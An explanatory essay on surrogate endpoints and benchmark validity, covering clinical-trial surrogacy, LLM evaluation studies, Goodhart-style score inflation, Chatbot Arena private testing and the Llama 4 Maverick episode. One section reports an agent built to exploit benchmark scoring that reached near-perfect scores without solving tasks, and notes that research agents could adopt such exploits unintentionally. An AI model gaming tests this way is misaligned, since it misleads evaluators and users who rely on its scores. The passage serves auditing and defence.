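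Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). A measure deserves the name "surrogate" only if testing whether the treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. For a treatment $Z$, a surrogate $S$ and an outcome $Y$, he gave two main conditions:

$$P(Y \mid S) \neq P(Y) \quad \text{and} \quad P(Y \mid S, Z) = P(Y \mid S).$$

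The first condition is that the surrogate carries information about the outcome. The second is that it captures the treatment's whole effect, so that once we know $S$, we learn nothing more about $Y$ from knowing which treatment the patient received. In the support example, a correct reply from the new method must help a customer exactly as often as a correct reply from the old one. The second condition fails if the new method is so slow that some customers leave.

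A correlation is enough to meet the first condition, and researchers can usually check that condition easily, but the second is much harder to establish. Molenberghs (2002) adds that the conditions match Prentice's definition only when the endpoints are binary, such as alive or dead.

Without the second condition, a treatment can improve a surrogate that is associated with good outcomes and still make the outcome worse. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and it can happen even when the treatment has no side effects. Suppose half of a company's customers are beginners, who can't act on even a correct answer, and half are experts, who solve their problem whenever the answer is correct.

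| | Correct answers, old method | Correct answers, new method | Problems solved, old method | Problems solved, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 50% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Experts | 80% | 70% | 80% | 70% |
| All customers | 65% | 70% | 40% | 35% |

The new method's accuracy is 5 points higher, but the share of problems it solves is 5 points lower. Correct answers never harm anyone in this example. The improvement went to people who couldn't use it, and the average score doesn't show this.

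### Using many trials instead of one

A single trial gives one effect on the surrogate and one on the outcome, which is too little to show how the two are related. Buyse and Molenberghs extended Prentice's approach in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (1998), then worked with several colleagues to develop a method that combines many trials. Each trial becomes one point on a graph, with the treatment's effect on the surrogate on one axis and its effect on the outcome on the other. If the points lie close to a line, the surrogate has trial-level surrogacy, and researchers can predict a new treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate.

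This is a different question from whether patients with better surrogate values do better, which statisticians call individual-level validity. *Statistical Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Studies*, by Molenberghs, Alonso Abad and colleagues, reports separate measures of the two for a set of schizophrenia trials. Irregular heartbeats had good individual-level validity, since they predicted which patients would die. But they were a poor basis for prescribing the drugs, because suppressing them did not prevent deaths.

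Economists have a similar problem when they want to know a policy's effect decades later. Athey and colleagues (2019) proposed a surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome. *Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) describes how Athey and colleagues applied it to a job-training programme in California, using employment and earnings soon after the training in place of later results. Economists estimate how the short-term measures relate to the long-term outcome in one group of people, then apply that relationship to the people in the experiment. Using several measures makes it less likely that the programme affects the outcome in a way none of them captures. But the relationship must be the same in both groups. The measures together must also capture the programme's whole effect on the long-term outcome, which makes this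 method closer to Prentice's approach than to trial-level validation.

### From drug trials to benchmark gains

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies trial-level surrogacy to products built on language models. It treats each change to a product, such as a new prompt or a different model, as the equivalent of a drug trial. Developers measure how the change affects scores on an offline test and how it affects users in an A/B test, which randomly gives some users the old version and others the new one. They can skip the A/B test for a later change only if, across earlier changes of the same kind, the effect on offline scores predicted the effect on users.

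Evaluators usually offer other evidence. They show that a grader agrees with people about individual answers, or that models with higher scores are also the ones people prefer. Schultzberg gives an example of how misleading the comparison between models can be. Take two classes of system, one with average scores and outcomes of −3 and the other with averages of +3, on scales where the variance within each class is 1. Within each class, scores and outcomes are unrelated. If researchers pool the two, the squared correlation is

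$$R^2_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{3^4}{(1+3^2)(1+3^2)} = 0.81.$$

The correlation comes entirely from the gap between the two classes, so it would help a customer choose between an outdated model and a current one. Within either class, gains of about 3 points do not predict better outcomes, so the correlation would not help someone judge a gain of that size between two similar models.

The relationship between changes can also look weaker than it is. Schultzberg measures it by $R^2$, the share of the variation in true outcome effects that true score effects explain. Both effects come with noise, because the test has a limited number of items and the A/B test has a limited number of users. His main example is a support agent whose outcome is the share of customers who get their problem resolved without reaching a human or coming back within seven days. True effects on the test score have a variance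 of 4 and measurement noise adds 1, while true effects on resolution have a variance of 0.09 and noise adds another 0.09. A true $R^2$ of 0.6 then appears as

$$\frac{4}{4+1} \times \frac{0.09}{0.09+0.09} \times 0.6 = 0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24.$$

Schultzberg subtracts the known noise from the observed variances. Without this correction, a company that found an $R^2$ of 0.24 in its records might wrongly conclude that its test was nearly useless.

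### The chance that a 3-point gain brings no benefit

The same model gives the probability that a measured gain comes with no improvement for users. Schultzberg assumes that true effects on the score and the outcome follow a joint normal distribution across changes, with averages of 0.5 and 0.05 points. After a measured gain of $x$ with standard error $\sigma$, the effect on the outcome has the mean and variance

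$$m = 0.05 + \frac{c}{4+\sigma^2}(x - 0.5), \qquad v = 0.09 - \frac{c^2}{4+\sigma^2},$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the two true effects. With $R^2 = 0.6$, it is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 4 \times 0.09} \approx 0.465$. For a gain of 3 points with a standard error of 1 point, the expected improvement in resolution is 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The probability of no benefit is therefore

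$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.28}{0.22}\right) \approx 0.10,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The paired standard error in the invented example was 1.73 points, which raises the probability to about 19%. The table also gives the result for weaker and stronger relationships.

| Standard error of the 3-point gain | $R^2 = 0.3$ | $R^2 = 0.6$ | $R^2 = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 points (500 items) | 27% | 19% | 11% |
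| 1 point (about 1,500 items) | 21% | 10% | 2% |
| 0 (unlimited items) | 15% | 4% | under 0.1% |

Without any test, a typical change would have a 43% chance of bringing no benefit, so even a noisy 3-point gain is useful evidence. Adding test items reduces this risk most when the score is strongly related to the outcome, and much of the risk remains however many items the developers write if that relationship is weak.

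Schultzberg turns these probabilities into a rule. If a company accepts a 10% risk of adopting a change that doesn't help, it should adopt changes that gain more than 2.94 points, drop those that lose more than 3.02 points, and run an A/B test on the rest. These thresholds assume a standard error of 1 point. A 3-point gain would then just pass. With the invented example's standard error, the threshold for adoption rises to about 4.4 points, so the company should run an A/B test on a 3-point gain. A company that follows this rule can decide on about a fifth of all changes without an A/B test.

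The percentages are illustrative, because Schultzberg chose the variances and the $R^2$ of 0.6 for his example. The normal distribution is also a strong assumption. In one simulation, he drew one change in five from a group with a weaker link between score and outcome. Following the rule then meant adopting unhelpful changes 26% of the time, instead of the intended 10%.

The records can also make the relationship look too strong. If a company computes both the score and the outcome from the same user sessions, chance variation in those sessions may raise both. In another simulation, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors in the score and the outcome made an $R^2$ of 0.6 look like 0.86. The relationship can also look too strong if the records include only changes that had already passed an earlier test.

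The hardest requirement for a new research idea to meet is that it belong to the same class as the earlier changes. For example, data from two hundred past adjustments to a prompt are weak evidence that a higher score predicts a better outcome for a new architecture. The same problem arises for a drug with a new mechanism, which is why Fleming and DeMets would accept lower blood pressure as evidence for low-dose diuretics but not for a new type of drug.

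### A precise measurement that predicted almost nothing

Schultzberg also tried his method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on its readers. After removing faulty and small experiments, he had 183 headline changes. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, rated each headline five times, from 0 to 100, on how clearly it told readers what they would get. The outcome was how often people clicked.

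Noise would have reduced the observed $R^2$ to about 68% of its true value. Even after correcting for this, $R^2$ was only 0.023, so noise was not the main difficulty. The rule would have adopted a headline only if its rating rose by more than 134 points. That is impossible on a 100-point scale, so every change would have gone to an A/B test.

This result shows that a precise score can have almost no connection with an outcome that its users might have expected it to predict. It doesn't show that ratings by language models are poor surrogates in general. Schultzberg asked for ratings of clarity, but the outcome was whether readers clicked, and a headline that withholds the point may well attract more clicks than a clear one. Each group of similar headline changes also had only 9 to 27 changes, so a useful relationship within one group could have gone unnoticed.

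### Graders that are less accurate for one system

A grader adds a different kind of error when it judges one system's answers less accurately than another's. If it recognises 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones for both systems, every true difference shrinks to 85% of its size, because $0.90 + 0.95 - 1 = 0.85$. A true gain of 2 points then appears as 1.7, and the better system still scores higher.

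Now suppose the grader recognises only 87% of the new system's good answers, perhaps because it is less used to their style. If 65% of the new system's answers are good, the measured gain becomes

$$0.85 \times 2.0 - 0.03 \times 65 = -0.25 \text{ points}.$$

A real improvement now looks like a small loss. Adding test items only makes the wrong result more precise. Language models are known to favour their own writing when they grade, so this kind of error is a realistic concern.

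Grader error can also create a gain. If both methods in the invented example were right 70% of the time, but the grader recognised 90% of the old method's correct answers and 93% of the new method's, the new method would appear to lead by $0.03 \times 70 = 2.1$ points, which is most of the 3-point gain.

Evaluators can detect the problem by having people label a sample of answers from both systems and calculating the grader's accuracy for each system. The grader's average agreement with people across many systems would not reveal it. The samples must be large, because a difference of 3 percentage points in accuracy is enough to cause the problem.

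### Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

The most direct way to check a benchmark is to measure the outcome itself. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this for SWE-bench Verified in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). It asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written fixes as if someone had submitted them to their projects. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025 and covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each fix.

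Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own past decisions. METR measured this by mixing in 47 human fixes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, its adjusted acceptance rate would be 50%.

On average, the models passed the benchmark's tests on about 56% of the tasks, and their adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points lower (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. Some of the rejected fixes broke other code or didn't properly solve the problem, while others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions.

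METR assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found one where a valid fix had failed, though OpenAI's audit suggests that such cases are more common among the hardest tasks. The study also gave each model only one attempt and no chance to respond to the reviewer, a disadvantage that human programmers rarely face. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the complaints about style.

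This 24-point gap concerns the level of the scores. METR has weaker evidence on whether a benchmark gain predicts a gain in acceptance. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the test score.

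Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the number of tasks that passed the tests rose from 51 to 60 of 95, a gain of more than 9 percentage points, but acceptance hardly improved. Many fixes that would previously have failed the tests now passed them but failed on code quality. The next step, to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, added only three passes, and most of the improvement was in code quality. A reader who saw only the benchmark scores would have thought the first step much more useful to maintainers. However, five models are far too few to estimate trial-level surrogacy, and newer models may behave differently.

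Even acceptance by maintainers is only a surrogate for productivity. Early in 2025, METR reported that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI tools, at a time when the best models could solve 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. More code doesn't lead to proportionally more releases if people still have to review it, combine it with other work and decide what to release.

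### Chatbots that know the diagnosis

A similar comparison in medicine involved members of the public. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a randomised trial by Bean and others, which is separate from the review of benchmark papers described earlier. Language models given a complete description of a case in a single message identified the right condition 95% of the time and the right action, such as going to hospital, 56% of the time. When people described the case in their own words and made the decision after talking to a model, they got the condition right 34% of the time and the action right 44% of the time. People without a language model did just as well.

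Raman and colleagues estimated where the 61 points between 95% and 34% went by changing one condition at a time:

| Conditions | Correct condition identified | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write one complete message | 95% | |
| Patients write one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients and the model exchange several messages | 64% | 19 points |
| Patients make the final decision | 34% | 30 points |

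A better benchmark could capture the first two drops by using patients' own messages and longer conversations. The last drop comes from what people do with the advice, so measuring it requires a study with real users. Each drop's share of the total depends on the order in which Raman and colleagues changed the conditions, and they don't expect the same numbers in other settings.

The chatbots did very well on the surrogate, but, as in CAST, this didn't lead to better outcomes. People given the chatbots did no better, whereas the treated patients in CAST did worse. The trial doesn't show that a higher benchmark score would be useless. A model that asked better questions or gave clearer advice might help people more, but a test that supplies all the facts in one message can't measure either skill.

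Raman and colleagues describe another study, by Abaluck and others, which shows that users' approval can also mislead. Health workers who received advice from a language model rethought their diagnoses and the tests they ordered, and preferred the notes they wrote with its help. But they were no better at giving tests, such as those for malaria, to the patients who needed them.

### When a surrogate is still worth using

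Even though surrogates fail this often, researchers don't always measure the outcome itself, because detecting a small effect requires a large trial. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming point out in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* that many factors affect how a patient feels, functions or survives, which reduces the effect researchers can expect from any one treatment.

Measuring a gain on a test can take far fewer observations than measuring the outcome it predicts. In Schultzberg's example, a 3-point gain on the test predicts an increase of about 0.28 percentage points in the share of customers whose problem is resolved. If that share is normally about 60%, an A/B test with 80% power would need roughly 480,000 customers in each group to detect that increase. Measuring the test gain with a standard error of 1 point takes about 1,500 items. A small company may never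 have enough customers for the A/B test, so without a surrogate it would have no evidence at all.

Fleming and DeMets thought surrogates were useful for screening. A small trial can use one to find out whether a drug has any effect and is promising enough for a large trial, which should then measure the real outcome. Most machine learning research is at the screening stage. A benchmark is a reasonable way to choose which three of fifty ideas to develop, since a wrong choice wastes some time and later tests can correct it. It is a weaker basis for replacing a system that patients depend on.

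A surrogate can also support the final decision when developers have a good record of how similar changes affected both the surrogate and the outcome, the new gain is measured precisely, and a mistake would be easy to reverse. Few developers have such a record. Even with 200 past changes, 13% of Schultzberg's simulated records produced a rule whose error rate exceeded its 5% target. With 400 changes, 6% did.

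In machine translation, Kocmi and colleagues asked how many points a system must gain on an automatic metric before people notice that its translations are better. This threshold must be found separately for each metric, because a point on one scale can represent a much larger change than a point on another. It helps readers dismiss gains that nobody would notice, but a noticeable gain may still not make the translations more useful.

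### Continuing to test after adopting a surrogate

A company that starts to rely on a surrogate also stops collecting the data that could show the surrogate has failed. Under Schultzberg's rule, the company releases changes with large gains without an A/B test, so nobody measures their real effect. It keeps testing only changes with moderate scores, and those results can look normal even when large gains no longer predict a real benefit. That could happen because the users change, or because developers have learned to raise the score without improving the product.

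Schultzberg's remedy is to A/B test a random sample of the changes that pass anyway. The sample must be random because developers who audit only the changes they already doubt will get a distorted picture of the rest. Companies can run these audits after release to avoid delaying the changes.

He simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. From the seventh period, larger true gains on the test brought smaller benefits and eventually harm. Without audits, the company adopted about 19 changes per period, and 31% of them failed to help users, up from about 6% before the seventh period. The rule allowed 10%. Watching the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. When the company audited 40% of the changes that passed, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically three or four periods after the problem began.

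An audit rate of 40% is high, and Schultzberg does not settle what the best rate is. A company that adopts many changes can learn enough by auditing a smaller share of them. One that adopts only a few would have to audit most of them, so using the surrogate would save it little.

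## Accounting for pressure to raise the score

Schultzberg's simulated company had problems when larger gains on its test began to bring smaller benefits. Developers can cause this change once their pay, funding or reputation depends on the score. In the invented example, a 3-point gain is stronger evidence if the developers first saw the benchmark after finishing their method than if they spent a year trying to top its leaderboard.

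### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Three claims from the mid-1970s concern what happens when people act on a statistic, and they are easy to confuse.

In Sydney in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart presented an observation about central banking: whichever measure of money the authorities chose as a target soon lost its relationship to incomes or inflation, because bankers changed their behaviour (Radix UK, *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*). As Goodhart (2006) words the law, any observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, is a later paraphrase and sounds more absolute.

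In 1976, Donald Campbell, the psychologist who had proposed convergent and discriminant evidence, argued that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Ravitch, 2012, *What Is Campbell's Law*). Campbell goes further than Goodhart by including harm to the process being measured. In schools, test scores may stop tracking what pupils learn, and the teaching may also get worse.

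Robert Lucas's critique, also from 1976, is that economic forecasts can fail when policy changes, because they rely on relationships estimated under the old policy and people adapt their behaviour to the new one. The standard example is the apparent trade-off between inflation and unemployment, which a government could not rely on once people came to expect the inflation. A forecast can fail this way even if nobody cheats or tries to influence the statistic.

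Suppose a company's records show that a 3-point gain on its support benchmark usually brings a 0.28-point increase in resolved problems, and the company then offers bonuses for benchmark gains. Lucas's argument implies that the old records may no longer predict how much a gain will increase resolved problems. Goodhart's law suggests that the link will weaken. Under Campbell's law, developers may also neglect whatever the benchmark omits, which could leave customers worse off than before the bonuses. None of the three specifies how large the effect will be.

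### Rewarding one task out of two

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when a reward does this kind of harm. They started from a dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test. In the model, the outcome depends on how effort on one task changes the cost of effort on the other.

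Take a researcher who spends $t_1$ hours a week raising a benchmark score and $t_2$ hours making the system reliable, which nobody measures. Her cost is

$$C(t_1,t_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(t_1^2 + t_2^2) + c\,t_1 t_2 - m(t_1+t_2).$$

The number $c$ is positive if the tasks compete for her attention and negative if work on one makes the other easier. The number $m$ reflects how much she enjoys the work, so she does some of each without a bonus. If the company pays a bonus of $\alpha$ for each benchmark hour (or for the points that an hour produces), she works until

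$$t_1 + c\,t_2 - m = \alpha \quad \text{and} \quad t_2 + c\,t_1 - m = 0.$$

Let $m$ be such that she would spend 4 hours on each task without a bonus. Suppose each hour on the benchmark is worth 1 to users and each hour on reliability is worth 3.

| | Benchmark hours | Reliability hours | Value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Bonus of 3, tasks compete ($c = 0.5$) | 8 | 2 | 14 |
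| Bonus of 3, tasks help each other ($c = -0.5$) | 8 | 6 | 26 |

The bonus doubles the benchmark hours in both cases, so the score rises by the same amount. Someone who saw only the score could not tell whether users had gained or lost.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive the best bonus when only the first task is measurable:

$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}.$$

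Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the values of an extra hour on each task, $r$ is the researcher's dislike of risk and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the measure. $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ show how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and $C_{12}$ shows how work on one affects the other. In the example, $C_{11}$ and $C_{22}$ are 1 and $C_{12}$ is $c$. With a noiseless measure, the best bonus is 2.5 if the tasks help each other and −0.5 if they compete. A negative bonus would pay the researcher for a lower score, which she could easily produce on purpose, so the company should pay no bonus if the tasks compete. Noise also reduces the best bonus for tasks that help each other, from 2.5 to 1 when $r\sigma^2 = 2$.

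Companies can also change how they divide tasks among employees instead of changing how they pay them. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another, then offer strong rewards only to the first. A laboratory could let one team compete for benchmark scores while another, whose rewards don't depend on those scores, works on reliability. Separating the work is harder when the same design decision affects both scores and reliability.

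### Which items should count most?

A laboratory that competes on a benchmark chooses among many kinds of work, and the benchmark's designer influences that choice by weighting the items. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt the multitask model to this problem:

1. The designer publishes a score $v^\top y$, where $y$ lists the results on the items and $v$ lists their weights.
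2. The laboratory chooses how much effort $a$ to put into activities such as collecting more training text or writing worked examples. The results are $y = Aa + \varepsilon$, where $A$ records how much each activity improves each item and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The effort costs $\tfrac{1}{2}a^\top C a$, where the matrix $C$ sets the cost of the activities.
3. The laboratory maximises its expected score, minus the cost of effort and a penalty for risk. Its best choice is $a = C^{-1}A^\top v$.
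4. The designer anticipates this choice and looks for the weights that bring society the most value, after subtracting the laboratory's costs and the penalty for risk.

The best weights are

$$v = (M + rS)^{-1} M w.$$

The vector $w$ gives the value to society of improving each item, and $r$ is the laboratory's dislike of risk. The matrix $S$ is the covariance of the noise, which describes how noisy each item is and which items' errors are correlated. The matrix $M = AC^{-1}A^\top$ describes how easily effort improves the items. An entry linking two items is large if some easy activity improves both.

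For a single item with improvability $x$ and noise variance $s$, the formula becomes

$$v = \frac{xw}{x + rs}.$$

If $x = 4$ and $rs = 1$, the weight should be 80% of the item's value to society. With four times the noise, it should be 50% of that value. Without noise, the weight should equal the value, however hard the item is to improve. Most benchmarks use a plain average, which treats every item as equally valuable and equally noisy.

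Haupt and colleagues then examined OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks for language models. To estimate $w$, they used a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over their tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. They had a language model, checked against human judgements, match each benchmark item to the work activities it drew on most. Under the automation measure, only 6% of the weighted matches fell on activities where workers welcomed AI both as a replacement and as an assistant, while more than a quarter fell on activities where they wanted little or no AI. In a comparison of 317 items, each of the 52 maths items did worse than at least one general-knowledge item when both kinds of preference were taken into account.

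Haupt and colleagues also estimated the cheapest way to improve each item, which was training on worked examples for 50.3% of the items, reinforcement learning for 35.4% and more general pretraining for 14.3%. The median cost was 29 times higher in the pretraining group than in the worked-examples group. They suggest that equal weights lead laboratories to focus on the cheap items. That need not be a mistake, since their formula gives an item that is cheaper to improve at least as much weight, other things being equal. After an adjustment for difficulty, items from HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings to short passages, were also about three times as noisy as items from MMLU.

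The result about maths depends on whose welfare counts. Haupt and colleagues acknowledge that a survey of workers leaves out consumers, companies, students, scientists, safety and long-run innovation. Someone who valued AI mainly for scientific discovery might well rank the maths items first. The cost and noise estimates come from models with 4 billion and 410 million parameters, much smaller than today's leading systems. The study also does not calculate a full set of best weights for OLMES.

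The model also assumes that society values the item results themselves. A memorised answer then counts as much as a reasoned one, so the weights can redirect honest effort but can't correct for leaked answers or faulty scoring.

### Score inflation in American schools

Schools provide the best evidence on how much pressure can distort a score. American states have attached rewards and penalties to one test while some of the same pupils, or similar ones, took other tests that carried no consequences. If scores on the first test rise faster than what it is meant to measure, researchers call the difference "score inflation".

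Daniel Koretz and three colleagues reported an early case in 1991. A large school district had replaced one commercial maths test with another, and the average score of its third-graders fell by about half a school year. Four years later, scores on the new test had climbed back to the old level. The researchers then gave some pupils the old test, which teachers no longer had a reason to prepare them for. They scored about half a school year lower than pupils had before the switch. This means scores on the new test had recovered mostly because of familiarity with that test rather than better maths.

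In the early 1990s, Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools based on their results on its own state test. Fourth-graders' reading scores on that test rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years. Their scores did not rise on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national test with no consequences for schools. Koretz and Sheila Barron found in 1998 that maths gains over four years were about four times as large on the state test as on the national one.

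Differences between the tests could explain part of these gaps, since a state test may cover topics that the state's schools teach but the national test omits. Pupils may also try less hard on the national test because it has no consequences, but that would lower their scores every year, so it would affect the gain only if their effort changed.

Some inflation is plain cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who was caught in 1989 passing answers to her students to improve her performance rating. In 2003, Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for cheating in Chicago by identifying classes whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next, and whose answer sheets contained improbable patterns, such as identical runs of answers from many pupils. They estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary school classrooms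 each year, and that fairly small changes in incentives strongly affected how often it happened.

In 2002, the school authorities let Jacob and Levitt test the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms. Scores dropped sharply in the classes that the method had identified as likely cheaters. Classes that had made large gains without suspicious answers kept those gains. A large gain alone therefore did not show cheating, but a second test under controlled conditions could distinguish cheating from good teaching.

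Pressure can waste effort even when the scores still rank schools correctly. Education Next gives the example of a programme that leads every school to spend three weeks on test preparation. Differences between schools' scores still track differences in achievement, but every pupil loses three weeks of lessons.

### Auditing a benchmark gain

Koretz's method carries over to machine learning in three steps:

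1. Find or write an audit test that covers the same content as the benchmark in a different form, and that brings developers no reward.
2. Run the old and new systems on both tests.
3. Compare the two gains, after putting them on a common scale if the tests differ in difficulty.

A fresh test set such as GSM1k is a weaker audit. GSM1k closely imitated the style of GSM8K's problems, so it could reveal memorised problems but not a skill that works only on problems in that style. An audit of school maths might instead test whether models can find errors in a household budget. Good audit scores also have to stay unrewarded, because once companies quote them in their announcements, developers have a reason to prepare for the audit too.

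Suppose the new method in the invented example gains 3 points on the benchmark and 1 point on an audit test of the same size and difficulty. Two of the 3 points would seem to be inflation. But each gain has a standard error of about 1.73 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{1.73^2 + 1.73^2} \approx 2.4 \text{ points}.$$

A difference of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 5,800 items on each test. Because auditing one small gain takes so many items, evaluators will usually learn more by comparing several years of progress on the two tests, where the gains are much larger.

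### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The organisers turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which rates competitors from their wins and losses. On the usual scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

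New prompts arrive every day, so developers can't prepare for a fixed list of questions. But Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies had an advantage because they could test variants privately and publish a score only for the one they released. Between January and March 2025, the researchers identified 27 unreleased variants from Meta on the main leaderboard, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

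To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Singh and colleagues also simulated the practice but reported inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 variants in the summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 in the main text.

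LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit variants, subject to capacity. It also says that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margin of error, and that the size of the boost in the simulation came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. LMArena's own simulation, based on Arena data, gave a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and the boost disappeared as new votes came in.

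The operators' *Feedback on Figure 7* separates two sources of the boost. One is luck, the same selection effect as in picking the best of many variants on a fixed test set. The other is that voters really do prefer some variants, and the operators consider finding those part of a benchmark's purpose.

The distinction is sound, and new votes do remove the luck, but not voters' real preference for a style that may be of little use elsewhere. A company with 27 attempts can find such a style more easily than a university with one. The public also never sees the scores of the other 26 variants. The programmer Simon Willison complained that an early reply from the operators didn't address this, and that leaving scores unpublished hides useful information about how well a company builds models. The operators have since promised that if a company tests more than 10 variants in parallel, they will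 mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has collected 2,000 new votes.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Most of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models, and the operators depend on the leaderboard's reputation.

Companies also receive data from the contests their models take part in. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. When they trained models on mixtures containing different shares of this data, raising the share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Auditors would look for this combination of a large gain on Arena-style prompts and little gain elsewhere. LMArena objects that a language model judges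 the answers on ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show that the same training would raise a score on the live leaderboard by as much.

### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it reported an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", in an announcement quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*. That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Users soon noticed that the public model lacked the experimental version's expressive, emoji-filled answers.

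The operators published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version consistently gave longer and more heavily formatted answers in them. The operators said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters, and they changed their policy. The unmodified model later ranked below rivals that were months old, according to Neowin's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

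Meta had labelled the version experimental, and one of its executives denied manipulating the results. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports the interview.

The score of 1417 was poor evidence about the public model because it came from a different system, though it may have accurately measured what Arena voters liked. More votes would have made the score more precise, but it would still have come from a different system. Readers should therefore first check whether the system with the published score is the one they can use.

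### High scores without solving any tasks

Benchmarks for AI agents often use software to decide whether an agent has completed a task. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that a team at Berkeley built an agent to exploit weaknesses in eight of these benchmarks. The agent solved no tasks, but it scored 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, a test for general AI assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, a test of using a computer.

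This shows that a high score on these benchmarks doesn't guarantee any ability, but not that published scores came from exploits. The team was looking for weaknesses, which an ordinary developer may never have exploited. Evaluators can check by reading what an agent did in a sample of the tasks it supposedly solved. Benchmark developers can run a similar attack before release and fix the scoring if an agent that does no useful work scores above zero. Exploits matter to honest developers too, because an automated research agent that keeps any change that raises the score could adopt one without anyone intending it.

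### When competition produces real progress

Competition over scores has also directed effort to useful work. The architectures that came out of years of competition on ImageNet ranked in the same order on ImageNot, with similar relative improvements. Purely inflated gains would not have carried over to a dataset that didn't exist at the time. Singh and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that leaderboards have been pivotal in driving technological progress. But this evidence is historical and can't show how much of the progress depended on competition.

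Campbell also wanted people to keep measuring. The Fordham Institute reads his article as an argument for using both quantitative and qualitative indicators and taking concrete steps against manipulation. Campbell noted that an outside evaluator had uncovered the manipulation in a Texarkana scheme that paid for results.

Whether pressure to raise a score produces progress or inflation depends partly on which takes less work. Suppose that a laboratory's first point of real improvement takes two weeks, the second four, the third six and so on, while each point from test-specific tricks takes seven. A laboratory that cares only about its score will make three points of real improvement and get the rest from tricks. If the benchmark's developers keep the items private and fix flaws in the scoring, so that each point from tricks takes 15 weeks, the laboratory will make seven points of real improvement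 before it turns to tricks. On this reasoning, inflation is most likely near the top of a benchmark, where real improvement is slow and a small lead still attracts attention.

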